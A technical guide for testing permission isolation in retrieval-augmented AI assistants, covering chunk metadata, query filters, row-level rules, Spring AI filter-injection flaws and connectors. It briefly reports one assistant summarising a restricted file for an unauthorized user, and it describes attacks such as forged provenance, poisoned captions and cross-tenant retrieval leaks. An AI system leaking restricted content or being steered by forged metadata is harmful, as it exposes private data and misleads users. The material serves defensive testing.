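| Interpretation | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
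| Missing groups mean nobody may read the chunk | Loses the clause | No clause | No clause |
| Missing groups mean everyone at the company may read it | Gets the clause | Gets the clause: a leak | No clause |
| The company is missing too, and missing means unrestricted | Gets the clause | Gets the clause: a leak | Gets the clause: a leak |

The safe interpretation causes a problem that is harder to notice. Ana asks about the notice period and the assistant can't find one, although the contract is in the index. A positive control would catch this only if its question targeted the chunk containing the notice period.

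Questions are therefore a poor way to look for lost fields. If a fraction *p* of the chunks has lost a field, the chance that a random sample of *n* chunks contains none of them is approximately

$$(1-p)^n$$

If one chunk in 1,000 is faulty, a sample of 300 contains no faulty chunks about 74 per cent of the time. Listing the stored values for all chunks and counting them by document is much better. For the contract, the count would show 15 chunks with "Alder legal" and one with no value. The tester should also compare the values with the intended permissions, because a chunk marked "all staff" has a value, but it may be the wrong one.

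The tester needs to repeat the count after each operation that rebuilds chunks. *When Knowledge Changes* (2026) describes three such operations for testing how retrieval systems handle changes to their documents. One merges neighbouring chunks, another splits them, and the third cuts the document again from a different starting point, such as halfway through a chunk. A tester can run all three and check the access fields after each. Saving the contract as both a Word file and a scan is also useful, because different programs might process the two files and only one might copy the permissions.

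AppSec Labs covers this fault in its test of sensitive data in retrieved context, which lists chunks that have lost their provenance as a sign of failure. The direct fix is to write the text and the access fields in a single step and have the index reject any chunk that lacks those fields. NHIMG, an advisory site on the identities that software uses, also suggests a regular job that looks for orphaned chunks, stale metadata and broken inheritance, which is useful for faults that were in the index before the fix.

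### Missing, empty and malformed values

A missing field is only one of several bad values that a pipeline can store. The tester can give each of these to a separate marker document:

- an empty list of groups
- a group that no longer exists
- "Alder Legal" where the login system uses "alder-legal"
- one piece of text, "Alder legal, Alder sales", where the index expects a list of two groups

An empty permissions list causes the most trouble because developers can reasonably interpret it differently. One connector might write it for a public document and another when it fails to read the permissions. The filter then can't distinguish a holiday calendar from a confidential merger file. The fix is to give unrestricted documents an explicit value, such as "all staff", and to treat an empty or missing value as an error.

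The system should deny access when the metadata value is bad. Arceo and Narsing's software also denies access by default, unless a rule explicitly permits it. But if the denial is silent, a developer who hears that Ana can't find her contract may change the default to "all staff", which restores her access but also exposes every other document with a bad value to all staff. An alert with the document's identifier makes it easier to repair the label instead.

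Thornton's main experiment illustrates how unlabelled items can expose one tenant's data to another. It used a knowledge graph, a network that links chunks to the people, companies and systems they mention. The software first ran an ordinary search with a tenant filter, then followed links from the results to collect related text. The entries for shared names had no owner, because several tenants mentioned the same supplier or server. The software could therefore start from a document an engineer was allowed to see, follow a link to a shared supplier's name, and from there reach another tenant's confidential report.

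With 1,000 invented documents from four tenants, 334 of 350 ordinary questions retrieved at least one item that the user wasn't allowed to see. The filtered search alone retrieved none. In a collection of 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron, with departments standing in for tenants, 139 of 200 questions retrieved unauthorized items.

The leaked chunks had labels, but the software never checked them after the initial search, so the unlabelled names that Thornton calls the root cause are only part of the explanation. Checking every item collected from the graph stopped all the leaks. It also removed every shared name, including harmless ones, because the check treated an empty tenant as a mismatch. The check cut the average context for ordinary questions from 110 items to 56, still far more than the 10 from search alone.

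Thornton also randomly corrupted up to 5 per cent of the sensitivity labels and found no leaks with the check in place. Liu and colleagues cite this work for the opposite finding, that the defence remains vulnerable to corrupted labels. Thornton's result still gives little reassurance about Ana and Ben, who share a tenant and differ only in their groups, because the check relied mostly on the tenant labels, which remained correct.

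### When someone changes the labels

For the label-edit check, an administrator uses the assistant's own document settings to restrict the price list to Alder's legal team. Making the change there excludes any delay in copying permissions from the shared drive, which needs a separate test. The tester then reads every stored chunk and repeats one of Ben's earlier searches.

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, the weakness of storing permissions with each chunk is that a policy change has to update every chunk. A price list of 40 chunks needs 40 successful updates. If the owner agrees, the tester can stop the job after 20 updates and restart it to see whether it finishes the rest. If the job reports success with only 20 chunks updated, Ben can still read half the price list.

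Timing matters less, at least inside the index. *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) measured an average gap of 3.54 milliseconds between updating a document's metadata and updating its embedding when a system stored the two separately. The gap was zero when both changed in a single database transaction, which either completes in full or changes nothing. A tester is unlikely to catch such a short gap by hand, although the gap widens when the system is busy.

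A transaction that covers all the document's chunks would fix the half-finished update too. So would storing the permissions once per document and looking them up during the search, because one edit would then be enough. OWASP asks testers to confirm that restricting a document also takes effect in any retrieval cache. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which deleted embeddings remained in the index, and attackers could turn them back into text until the operator rebuilt the index. This matters if the software handles an edit by deleting the old chunks and adding new ones.

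### Titles, paths and citations

A forbidden document can leak information through its metadata even when its text stays hidden. Ben might learn a good deal from a path such as "Legal/Disputes/Birch/termination draft" or from the owner's name next to it.

To check for this, the tester asks about the Alder contract using Ben's account and searches the complete response for the contract's title, path, owner and document number. The complete response includes suggestions, source lists, link addresses, error messages and data that the server sends to the browser but the page doesn't display.

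AppSec Labs treats a citation to a document that the user can't open as a sign that retrieval has crossed a permission boundary. To judge how serious the problem is, testers can check the retrieval trace for the document's text. If the text is there, the search leaked the chunk and the citation only exposed the leak. If it isn't, the title probably came from somewhere else, such as a separate list of titles used for suggestions.

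A document that Ben is allowed to read can also reveal information about documents that he isn't. Suppose Ana keeps a shared copy of the price list in a folder named after a confidential merger. Ben is allowed to read the price list, but the assistant's citation shows him the full path, which includes the name of the merger.

The fix is to apply the document's permission check to its title, path and owner, and to send the browser only the fields it needs. A citation can use a random identifier instead of a path. Some products deliberately tell users that a document exists and whom to ask for access. If Alder wants that feature, the authorisation matrix should record who may know about a document separately from who may read it. Otherwise the tester will report intended behaviour as a leak.

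### A contract with a restricted annex

Inheritance is harder when one document needs more than one label, as with the contract whose fee annex only Alder's general counsel may read. Suppose the annex begins after token 8,300. With chunks of 500 tokens, the seventeenth covers tokens 8,001 to 8,500, so it contains 300 tokens that Ana may read and 200 that she may not.

If the chunk inherits the contract's general label, Ana gets the beginning of the annex. If it takes the stricter label, she loses access to 300 tokens of ordinary contract text. The second mistake is much safer, but splitting the text at the annex avoids both. Many pipelines also repeat some text between neighbouring chunks to preserve context, as Thornton's did with 50 tokens. That repetition must also stop at the annex.

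The tester puts one marker in the last sentence before the annex and another in the annex's first sentence. Ana should be able to retrieve the first marker but never the second. The tester then rebuilds the chunks from a different starting point and repeats both searches, because the original chunk boundary may have matched the start of the annex by chance.

*Everything Is a VisionBlock* describes a system in which each part takes its permissions from the nearest enclosing part that has an explicit ACL. An inner part may be stricter than a private part that contains it, but the system refuses to make it more open. This inheritance rule would suit the annex well. The system also gives every copied item a new ACL that belongs to the person who made the copy, which would be a poor rule for chunks. A chunk is a copy made by the pipeline's service account, so it has to keep the source's permissions.

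*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) argues that a model can infer sensitive information by combining harmless fragments from several documents. It favours finer control, with individual entities such as names filtered out and permissions checked again before the text reaches the model. This may be a sensible extra layer, but someone or something has to recognise every sensitive entity, and any that are missed will reach the model. The tester also has no clear expected result, because the authorisation matrix doesn't specify which conclusions Ana may draw from documents she may read.

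For most owners, the simplest fix is to store the annex as a separate file. The shared drive can then enforce the restriction too, and every chunk needs only its document's label. If the annex must stay in the contract, NHIMG advises assuming that a search may return any chunk on its own. Each chunk then needs a label that is safe without the rest of the document.

### Forged provenance

A chunk's author, date and source fields can affect whether it is trusted, even though they don't control who may read it. In a test from OWASP's AI Exchange, testers forge a chunk's source, timestamp, author or confidence field, then check whether the system gives it more weight than an unlabelled one. A larger version varies these fields across a batch of documents and measures the effect on the ranking and answers.

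Suppose the tester writes two Alder price lists that differ only in price, €12 in one and €15 in the other. With neutral labels on both, the assistant answers €15 in about half the runs. The tester then attributes the €15 list to Alder's finance department and repeats the question. If the assistant now answers €15 in 18 of 20 runs, the label has probably caused the change. Testing three metadata fields, each forged or neutral, in both document orders with ten repetitions takes 160 questions (8 × 2 × 10), few enough to run as a script.

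Experiments suggest that such labels have an effect. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models pairs of contradictory facts about invented people, places and organisations. All 13 favoured a fact with a named source over one with no source. They generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals. The sources were invented too, so the models were responding to the kind of name and not to a learned reputation. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference, so a tester should also vary the number of copies.

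Dates can affect the ranking. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, re-rank 100 passages before and after adding false dates, with the newest date on the lowest-ranked passage. One passage moved 95 places, but the average movement was between about two and five places, depending on the model. Even a shift of a few places can determine whether a chunk is included when the application puts only five in the prompt.

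Developers have good reasons to use dates. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) found in *Stale-Document Poisoning* that a single outdated document overturned 30 per cent of one model's correct answers and 37 per cent of another's. Re-ranking with accurate dates reduced such errors by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. The models adjusted only slightly to dates alone, but the larger ones nearly always changed their answers when told exactly when the old advice had stopped applying. A forged supersession date, such as "superseded on 1 March", may therefore do more damage than a forged publication date, and the test should include one if the application has a field for it.

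Attackers can abuse descriptive fields in a similar way. Edemacu and Shokri (2026), in *Hidden in the Metadata*, attacked systems that retrieve images with captions. These systems scored each image roughly as follows:

$$\text{score} = \alpha\,s_{\text{image}} + (1-\alpha)\,s_{\text{caption}}$$

Here each *s* measures how well the image or its caption matches the question, and α sets the balance between them. The attackers did not change the image, but wrote a false caption that closely matched the question and still fitted the picture. The model gave the false answer in up to 91 per cent of cases. The conditions favoured the attackers, because they wrote a caption for each question in advance and the systems retrieved only one or two images at a time. Even so, an owner who protects the images but lets anyone edit the captions leaves the caption's part of the score open to attack.

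None of these attacks breaks retrieval isolation by itself, because nobody receives a forbidden chunk. They are worse when combined with a forged company field. If Ben can label his file as Birch's and name Birch's legal department as its author, Chloe may get his false delivery time with a citation that looks reliable.

To prevent forged provenance, the pipeline should take the author and date from the source system's records of who saved the file and when, because the uploader can edit the file's internal properties. The application should leave any field it can't verify out of both the ranking and the prompt. Dropping all dates would be simpler but would lose the improvement that Ahmed and colleagues measured.

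## Testing query-time filters

Even when every chunk of the Alder contract has the right labels, the assistant has to check them against the person asking each time it searches. Developers do this in four main ways. Each fails differently, so the tester should find out which ones the owner uses before planning tests.

### Four designs and what one mistake exposes

When an application filters before searching, it works out what Ben may read and sends that to the index as a condition. OpenFGA, an open-source permissions system, describes a version in which the application first fetches a list of every document Ben may open. This suits users with access to few documents. Pan warns in *Vector Store Access Control* that most vector databases will reject a list of 50,000 documents or slow down. A condition based on groups stays short however many documents the groups may read. With either version,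 if a programmer forgets to attach the condition to a new search function, that function can search the whole index.

When an application filters after the search, it fetches the closest chunks, whoever owns them, and then drops the ones Ben may not read. OpenFGA calls this the most common approach. In its version, the application checks permissions before building the prompt, so the model never receives the forbidden chunks. Pan dismisses filtering after the search because the model has already read those chunks by then, but that is true only if the application filters the model's answer. The more serious weakness is that developers have to remember to add the check to every piece of code that calls the search. *Relevance Is Not Permission* (Kumar, 2026) mentions new agents and debugging scripts as places where they forget it.

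A row-level rule is a filter that the database itself adds to every query on a table. Kumar gives a tested example for the PostgreSQL database with pgvector, an extension that adds embedding search. Programmers can't forget to add this filter, so the dangerous mistakes are in how the assistant connects to the database. PostgreSQL exempts the table's owner unless the developer turns that exemption off, and it always exempts superusers and accounts with a privilege called BYPASSRLS. If the assistant connects with an exempt account, every user can read every row.

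The fourth design gives each tenant its own index, or its own namespace (a named partition of a shared index). If the application picks Birch's by mistake, Ana's search runs only on Birch's documents. A question about notice periods would then find Birch's notice clause, so Pan seems too optimistic here in expecting such a search to return empty or nonsensical results.

| Design | Example of one mistake | What Ben can then reach | Can it separate Ana from Ben? |
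| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter before the search | A new search function omits the condition | Any chunk in the index, a few per question | Yes |
| Filter after the search | A new agent skips the check | Any chunk in the index, a few per question | Yes |
| Row-level rule | The assistant connects with an exempt account | Every row in the table | Yes |
| Separate indexes | The application picks the wrong index | One other company's documents | Only with an index for each role |

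Keeping an index for each role takes more storage and more updating. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) points out that a chunk shared by several roles needs a copy for each. If 12 departments may read Alder's price list of 40 chunks, their indexes hold 480 chunks for that list, and a change to it has to be made in all 12 indexes. The paper finds that one shared index with a filter is more efficient when a user may read a large part of the collection. A sensible compromise for the contract assistant would be an index for each company with a group filter inside it. If the filter were forgotten, Ben could retrieve Alder's documents but not Birch's.

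*Beyond Similarity Search*, from May 2026, simulated 1,000 queries to try to measure how much it matters where the filter runs. Two queries leaked with the filter in application code, and none did with the filter in the database. Liu and colleagues cite this fall from 0.2 per cent to zero in favour of row-level rules.

The evidence is weak, though. The researchers chose which bugs to model in the application's filter, so the 0.2 per cent reflects those bugs and not how often real products leak. Although they also claim that nobody can forget the database filter, the tenant condition in the query printed in the paper is an ordinary clause that a programmer could leave out. Kumar considers such clauses fragile for this reason, especially when a model writes the query.

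### Testing a row-level rule

Patel (2026), who runs a penetration-testing firm, recommends reading the database's own records before sending any questions. These records show whether the rule is switched on for the table that holds the chunks, whether it applies to reads, and whether the assistant's account is exempt. Patel treats an exempt account as a finding even if no test has produced a leak, because then only the application's code keeps the tenants apart.

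The database also needs the identity of the user making each request. In Kumar's example, the application writes the user's company and groups into settings on the database connection before each search. Applications keep connections open and reuse them to save time, so one user's settings could still be there when the next request arrives. Kumar's settings expire at the end of each transaction. Pan's example sets the company for the whole connection and relies on the application to reset it, and Pan reports that experienced organisations have had incidents when the reset failed.

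To test for leftover settings, the tester limits a copy of the application to one database connection. She searches as Chloe, then as Ben, then sends a request that identifies no user. Ben should get only his own documents, and the last request should return no documents. With 20 connections, the fault might appear only when Ben got the one Chloe had just used.

A row-level rule can also hide a row's contents but reveal that the row exists. PostgreSQL sometimes looks up a query's condition in an index first and applies the rule only to the matches. A query that matches a hidden row therefore takes slightly longer than one that matches nothing. In *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, Espiritu and Cash (2026) used this difference to recover 99.99 per cent of the hidden social security numbers in an invented hospital table of a million patients. The attack took about two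 and a half hours and some 40 million queries.

Espiritu and Cash's attacker could write any read query, which a chat user can't do. For the contract assistant, the attack matters mainly if the model writes its own database queries. Espiritu and Cash stopped the attack in their test by putting the tenant's identifier first in each index and rewriting the policy so that the database could use that index. The attacker's accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Both changes were needed, and neither suits policies too complicated to express as a condition on the index.

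### An empty result can look like isolation

A search of a large index is usually approximate. It follows links between similar embeddings and collects a limited number of candidates instead of comparing the question with every embedding. With pgvector's approximate indexes, the database applies the filter only after collecting the candidates. pgEdge's *Filtering*, a copy of the pgvector documentation, gives the default as 40 candidates. If the user may read 10 per cent of the rows, four results remain on average. So the database can apply a condition after the search even if the programmer attached it beforehand, and the same is true of a row-level rule.

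The chance of getting nothing at all is easy to estimate. If the search collects *c* candidates and the user may read a share *s* of them, scattered at random, the chance that the filter removes every one is

$$(1-s)^c$$

| Candidates | Share the user may read | Average results left | Chance of an empty result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 10% | 1.5 | 21% |
| 40 | 10% | 4 | 1.5% |
| 40 | 1% | 0.4 | 67% |
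| 200 | 1% | 2 | 13% |

OpenFGA advises applications that filter after the search to fetch two or three times as many candidates as they need. For a prompt with five chunks, that means up to 15 candidates. The first row shows that this isn't enough for a user who is allowed to read only a tenth of the collection.

Arceo and Narsing measured the loss with sqlite-vec, a small search extension that, in their set-up, left the filtering to their software. They fetched five times as many candidates as they needed and then removed the forbidden ones. Recall@5 is the share of the correct results that appear among the first five:

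| Chunks in the index | Recall@5 | Leakage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0% |
| 50,000 | 0.002 | 0% |

At 50,000 chunks, the system maintained perfect isolation but found almost none of the relevant chunks. The exact recall figures need some caution because each equals 100 divided by the number of chunks. A search of real documents would be unlikely to produce such a regular pattern, so the set-up or the scoring probably accounts for part of it. The drop in recall is consistent with the pgvector documentation and with *Making HNSW actually work with WHERE clauses*, which reports that filtered searches in another database, DuckDB, often return nothing.

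Arceo and Narsing recommend databases that filter during the search, including pgvector, but pgvector loses results in the same way when it uses an approximate index with its default settings. pgEdge's *Iterative Index Scans* describes a remedy available since pgvector 0.8.0, iterative scanning, which continues the search until it has found enough permitted chunks or reached a limit. Kumar gives the default limit as 20,000 rows, so a very small tenant in a very large index could still get nothing.

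In a large index, then, an empty result for Ben can pass for isolation unless Ana's positive control succeeds with the same question.

The tester should also fill the test index with invented documents until it is about as large as the live one, because an index with only three invented contracts would show perfect recall and hide the problem. Ideally, the retrieval trace should list the candidates found before the filter ran. If Alder's notice clause is among Ben's candidates but missing from his results, the filter removed it. If the software can't log the candidates, the tester can word Ben's question almost exactly like the clause, which should then rank near the top.

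Developers who notice poor results often raise the number of candidates or turn on iterative scanning. The tester should repeat the negative tests after such a change, because the filter now has to exclude unauthorized chunks that the search previously didn't reach.

### Five checks, in order

Once Ana's searches work, the tester can move on to the filter itself, starting with whether Ben can choose which company the filter uses. If he can, there is little point in testing how it handles an empty list.

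| Check | What the tester does | Correct result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the values | Changes the company or groups in Ben's request | The server refuses the request or ignores the change |
| Omission | Removes the filter from Ben's request and from the model's search calls | Ben's results stay within his permissions |
| Coverage | Tries the same forbidden read by every retrieval route | No route returns the marker |
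| Unusual values | Uses missing values, empty lists and combined conditions | Results match the authorisation matrix |
| Errors | Breaks part of the permission check in a test copy | The search returns nothing, and staff get an alert |

### Who sets the filter

As with uploads, the server should take Ben's company and groups from his verified login. Patel checks this by intercepting the request that Ben's browser sends and looking for an index name, a company, a group list or a complete filter. The tester then changes one field at a time and compares the citations in the responses or, preferably, the retrieval traces.

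Patel describes three possible outcomes. If changing the field brings back another company's documents, the server is using the filter value sent by the browser, and isolation has failed. If the server refuses the request, the check works. If the server ignores the field and returns Ben's usual results, it is building the filter itself, which is the safest design. The last outcome is convincing only if Birch has a marker document that answers the question. Otherwise, Ben's results might stay the same because Birch had nothing relevant.

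Products with separate indexes need one more test, because the server may check the login and then accept any index name. The tester sends Ben's login with the name of Birch's index, then Chloe's login with the name of Alder's. Both requests should fail. Patel reports that this fault is common and usually rated more serious than the prompt injection findings in the same report.

The model may also be able to set the filter. If it runs its own searches, the tester reads the search tool's definition, which lists the parameters the model can set, such as the search words and the year. If the company is one of them, the tester can send the search call directly, once with "Birch" as the company and once with that parameter missing. This is quicker than planting an instruction to change the company, which the model may ignore by chance. It is safer to leave the company out of the tool definition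 and have the server add it after the model has set the other parameters.

In Kumar's design, any session can change the setting that holds the user's company, so a model allowed to write and send its own database queries could change it to Birch. Kumar recommends letting the model call only a fixed search function, or having the database check the user's identity against a signed token.

### One missing check on three routes

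A demonstration from August 2026 shows how a single omission can reappear across a product. 大魔術熊貓工程師 (2026), in *Day 15｜Microsoft Foundry 的 AI Agent 攻防實戰*, a post on the Taiwanese site iThome, built a small retrieval program with two invented companies. An employee of one company tried to get the other's private purchasing policy, and succeeded by three routes:

- The search accepted a request to cover all tenants.
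- A cache returned the policy because someone at the other company had recently sent the same query.
- A function that fetches documents by identifier returned the policy without checking who was asking.

None of these attempts needed a trick prompt. For the search, the employee made an ordinary request for the other company's policy. The author then repaired the program and repeated the search, which no longer returned the policy. The employee could still find their own company's expense policy, so the repair hadn't blocked everything. The program ran on one computer and never connected to Microsoft's search service, so the demonstration illustrates a type of mistake, not a flaw in a Microsoft product.

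The authorisation matrix for the contract assistant already tests these three routes separately. Search itself divides into several more, and operators may have routes of their own, so the tester would try Ben's forbidden read by at least these:

| Route | How the filter can go missing | How to test it as Ben |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vector search | The developer forgot it, or Ben's request can override it | Ask about notice periods in words close to the clause |
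| Keyword search | The search function is older than the permission system | Search for the contract's marker string |
| Hybrid search | Only one of the two searches has the filter | Ask one question that matches by meaning and another that matches by marker |
| Re-ranking | The filter runs after the re-ranker | Look for the clause in the text sent to the re-ranker |
| Fetch by identifier | The function checks that the document exists but not who may read it | Request the contract, and then one of its chunks, by number |
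| Administrative endpoints | The endpoint serves operators and has no notion of a user | Call it with Ben's login and with no login |

Hybrid search is worth testing with both an ordinary question and one that uses the exact words of Alder's clause, because the keyword search may be unfiltered even when the vector search is filtered. If the application merges the two result lists and keeps the top five, the clause may rank sixth for Ben's ordinary question and appear only for the second.

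Re-ranking can leak text that never reaches the prompt. Suppose the application fetches 50 chunks, sends them to another company's re-ranking service and only then applies the filter. Ben's answer contains nothing from Alder's contract, but his question has caused the application to send the contract's text to another company. 大魔術熊貓工程師 counts the boundary as broken once a forbidden chunk reaches the re-ranker. That is right if the re-ranker is an outside service. If it runs on the same server as the filter, the owner and the tester should agree in advance whether this counts as a failure, as with other chunks that the application fetches and drops.

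Testers can easily overlook fetching by identifier because users may never do it themselves. Some retrievers find one chunk and then fetch its neighbours by number to give the model more context. In the contract with the restricted annex, Ana's search could correctly return the last permitted chunk and then fetch the next one, which is the first chunk of the annex. Hard-to-guess identifiers don't solve the problem, because citations, logs and browser histories can reveal them.

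Administrative endpoints include the database's control panel. Patel reports that organisations often install vector databases with default settings and no login. Anyone who can reach a panel with no login can read the whole collection, so Patel advises testers to stop there and write up the finding.

### Missing values, lists and "or" conditions

A filter can work for Ana, Ben and Chloe and still fail for an account with unusual permissions. After putting bad values on the documents in the previous tests, the tester now puts them in the user's company and groups, which the filter receives.

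In PostgreSQL, comparing anything with a missing value gives a result that is neither true nor false, and the database leaves the row out. Kumar's policy relies on this to ensure that a request with no company matches no rows. Conditions that exclude documents can instead let them through when a value is missing. In some search engines, for example, a filter that withholds chunks marked "legal only" lets through chunks with no mark. A filter that lists what Ben may read is therefore safer than one that lists exclusions.

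Empty lists cause a similar problem. A newly registered employee may belong to no groups, so the filter receives an empty list. Some code drops any condition that has no values, which is convenient for optional conditions such as year or document type. If the code drops the permission condition, the new employee can search everything. Searching from the newly registered account in the authorisation matrix will show whether this happens.

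Kumar's example joins the user's groups into one comma-separated string, which the database splits at each comma. If Alder created a joint group called "sales,legal" and added Ben to it, the database would treat it as two groups, and Ben would gain access to anything open to a group called "legal". To test for this, the tester can create a group with a comma in its name, add one user, and check which documents that user can find. Passing the groups as a list, or using numeric IDs instead of names, avoids the mistake.

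"Or" conditions can go wrong through missing brackets. Suppose a developer wants Ben to see Alder documents that are open either to the sales team or to all staff, and writes: company is Alder *and* group is sales *or* group is all staff. Databases normally evaluate "and" before "or", so the last part stands alone and applies to every company:

| Document | Intended result for Ben | Actual result |
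| --- | --- | --- |
| Alder price list, open to all Alder staff | Return | Return |
| Alder contract, open to Alder's legal team | Withhold | Withhold |
| Birch contract, open to Chloe | Withhold | Withhold |
| Birch handbook, open to all Birch staff | Withhold | Return |

The original matrix of three documents would miss this fault because it has no Birch document that is open to all of Birch's staff, so the tester has to add one. The same fault can arise when an application combines its own filter with one the user chose, such as "2024 or 2025". The tester should therefore also repeat Ben's searches with every optional filter in the interface.

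### When part of the check fails

The service that supplies Ben's groups will sometimes be slow or unavailable. The safe response is to return no restricted documents. Developers trying to keep the product working sometimes have the application catch the error and repeat the search without the group filter, which can expose documents Ben isn't allowed to see.

In a test copy of the system, the tester can stop the group service, rename the permission field in the index and send a malformed company value, one at a time. After each change, Ben repeats a forbidden search. The tester then restores the system and repeats Ana's search to check that the fault is gone before the next test.

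Kumar found a small case of this kind only by running the code. On a fresh connection, PostgreSQL treats an unset company setting as missing, and the search returns no rows. On a reused connection, the same setting can come back as empty text, and the search fails with an error when the database tries to convert the text to a number. Neither result leaks anything. Kumar changed the policy so that both cases return no rows and no error.

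As with bad metadata, the operator still needs an alert. The application could also tell Ana that it couldn't check her permissions, as long as the message is the same whether or not a matching document exists.

### Filter-expression injection

A filter usually reaches the database as a short expression, such as "company equals Alder and year equals 2024". Many programs build this expression by joining pieces of text and putting quotation marks around each value. If a user's value contains a quotation mark, the database may treat the rest of the value as part of the condition. The user can then rewrite the filter through a field meant to hold only a year. To prevent this, the program has to escape such characters, marking them so that the database reads them as ordinary text.

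Spring AI, a framework for adding language models to Java applications, had several flaws of this kind in 2026. Spring's *CVE-2026-22729* (2026), published on 17 March, describes a flaw in filters written in JSONPath, a small language for selecting data by its fields. The framework inserted user-supplied values into these filters without escaping them. This affected applications that put such values into filters they relied on to separate tenants, roles or documents. NVD's *CVE-2026-22729 Detail* classes the flaw as a failure to neutralise special characters in an expression language. Descriptions differ on whether an attacker needs a login, which affects the severity score.

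According to *CVE-2026-22729* (2026) by SecureLayer7, the security firm that found the flaw, the framework's database adapters shared unsafe default code, and the adapters for PostgreSQL and Oracle never replaced it. Application developers had little chance of noticing, and a reviewer who read only the application's code would have found nothing wrong, because developers used a tool that builds the filter from separate fields and values, which looks safe. The framework turned the result into unsafe text afterwards. An automated testing agent found the flaw while the firm was auditing a related one, and a researcher confirmed it by hand.

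The repair made every adapter supply its own code for values and gave them a shared function that escapes text for JSON, the format that JSONPath searches. But the PostgreSQL adapter then placed the finished JSONPath filter inside an SQL query, and SQL has different special characters. Tenable's *Spring AI SQL Injection in PgVectorStore and friends* (2026) reports that an attacker could still break out of the SQL string with a character that has no special meaning in JSON. The framework also failed to escape field names, so an application that let users choose which field to filter on had a second vulnerability. Tenable found the problem in the adapters for PostgreSQL, Oracle and Couchbase, and showed that an attacker could delete other tenants' documents as well as read them.

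Spring's *CVE-2026-40967* (2026), published on 27 April, reports that this second flaw affects several adapters, but only in applications that pass user input as a filter expression. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-40967* (2026), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists versions up to 1.0.5 and 1.1.4 as vulnerable. Applications with only the March fix were therefore still exposed.

Other adapters had similar faults. Spring's *RediSearch Query via Unescaped TAG Filter Values in RedisVectorStore* (2026) covers unescaped filter values in the Redis adapter, and Spring's *CVE-2026-22743* (2026) covers field names in the Neo4j adapter. Spring's *CVE-2026-47835* (2026), published in June, covers the Elasticsearch, OpenSearch and GemFire adapters.

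| Published in 2026 | Flaw | What the framework failed to escape | Repaired versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 March | CVE-2026-22729 | Values in JSONPath filters | 1.0.4 and 1.1.3 |
| 26 March | CVE-2026-22744 | Values in Redis filters | 1.0.5 and 1.1.4 |
| 27 April | CVE-2026-40967 | Field names and values in several adapters | 1.0.6 and 1.1.5 |
| 12 June | CVE-2026-47835 | Special characters in Elasticsearch, OpenSearch and GemFire filters | 1.0.9 and 1.1.8 |

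These flaws break the isolation argument's premise that the index applies the filter faithfully. They can occur even when the server identifies Ben correctly and every chunk has the right label, and the model may not be involved at all. Even the database behaves correctly, because it applies the filter it receives. The fault is in the software that passes the developer's filter to the database and changes it on the way. The premise therefore has to cover the whole path from the verified login to the query that the database runs, whereas Arceo and Narsing's assumption mentions only the database.

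Ben may be able to bypass the filter even when the server takes the company from his verified login. Suppose the server correctly adds "company equals Alder" and then combines it with a year that Ben entered. If the framework doesn't escape the year, Ben can use that field to cancel the company condition. An application can pass the first of the five checks and still have this flaw.

To test for it safely, the tester works on an index that contains only invented documents:

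1. Find the framework's version and compare it with the latest advisories for the database in use.
2. List every user-supplied value that can enter a filter, including field names and identifiers.
3. Send each one a harmless value with punctuation, such as an invented department name in quotation marks.
4. Compare the result with that for a plain invented name. Both searches should find nothing, without an error.
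5. Read the database's query log to see whether the value arrived as ordinary text.

The list in the second step should include values that are not usually thought of as filters, such as conversation identifiers. GitLab's *Advisories for Maven/Org.springframework.ai/Spring-Ai-Advisors-Vector-Store package* (2026) describes a flaw in a framework that used the conversation identifier to search stored chats. An attacker could craft an identifier to retrieve other users' messages.

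An error in the fourth step is a strong sign that the punctuation changed the query. The tester can usually confirm this in the log without extracting another tenant's text, and should never try the deletion flaw on an index that anyone else uses. The tests also need a positive control, such as checking that staff at a company called O'Brien can still find their documents. Banning punctuation would stop the attack, but it would also lock out those staff because of the apostrophe in the company's name.

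Upgrading fixes the known flaws in Spring AI. The more general fix is to send values to the database separately from the query, so that a value can't run as part of the query, and to accept field names only from a fixed list. The program in 大魔術熊貓工程師's demonstration hard-codes the field and the comparison, and it escapes the company name even though the name comes from the server. A row-level rule would add protection behind the application's filter, but only if an injected query can't also change the setting that identifies the user's company.

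## Testing connector permissions

A filter applies the permissions that the connector copied from Alder's drive. The connector may have copied them wrongly, or it may not yet have picked up a later change.

### Copying with a service account or fetching as the user

Microsoft's *Connectors overview* distinguishes synced connectors from federated ones. A synced connector logs in to the drive with a service account, copies documents and their ACLs into the index, and periodically fetches changes. A federated connector searches the drive when Ana asks her question, without copying anything in advance. It uses delegated access, which means Ana has signed in to the drive and allowed the assistant to act for her. The assistant receives a token that works only for files Ana may read.

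| | Synced connector | Federated connector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Account that reads the drive | A service account | Ana's own |
| What decides whether Ana may read a file | The index's copy of the ACL | The drive |
| When a permission change takes effect | After the next sync | At the next request |
| What the tester mainly checks | That the copy matches the drive | That each request carries the asker's own token |

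Some products combine the two approaches. Topedia's *Self-Serve Sync Connectors in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat (Preview)* describes connectors that copy documents but sign in as each user, so only the person who made the connection can search the copies. AWS's *Amazon Quick now supports document-level access controls for Google Drive knowledge bases* (2026) describes an assistant that filters results using copied ACLs, then checks the user's current access with Google Drive before answering.

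Fetching files live avoids out-of-date permissions, but it can still leak information. Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools* describes tests from May 2026 in which four assistants tried to summarise SharePoint files. None could read a file that the user had no access to. But when an extra control limited a site to certain groups, Anthropic's Claude told a user outside those groups that a file existed and summarised it from search metadata. Microsoft was testing competitors, so it had an interest in finding faults, but testers can easily repeat the check by asking for a forbidden file by name through the live connector.

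### The confused deputy

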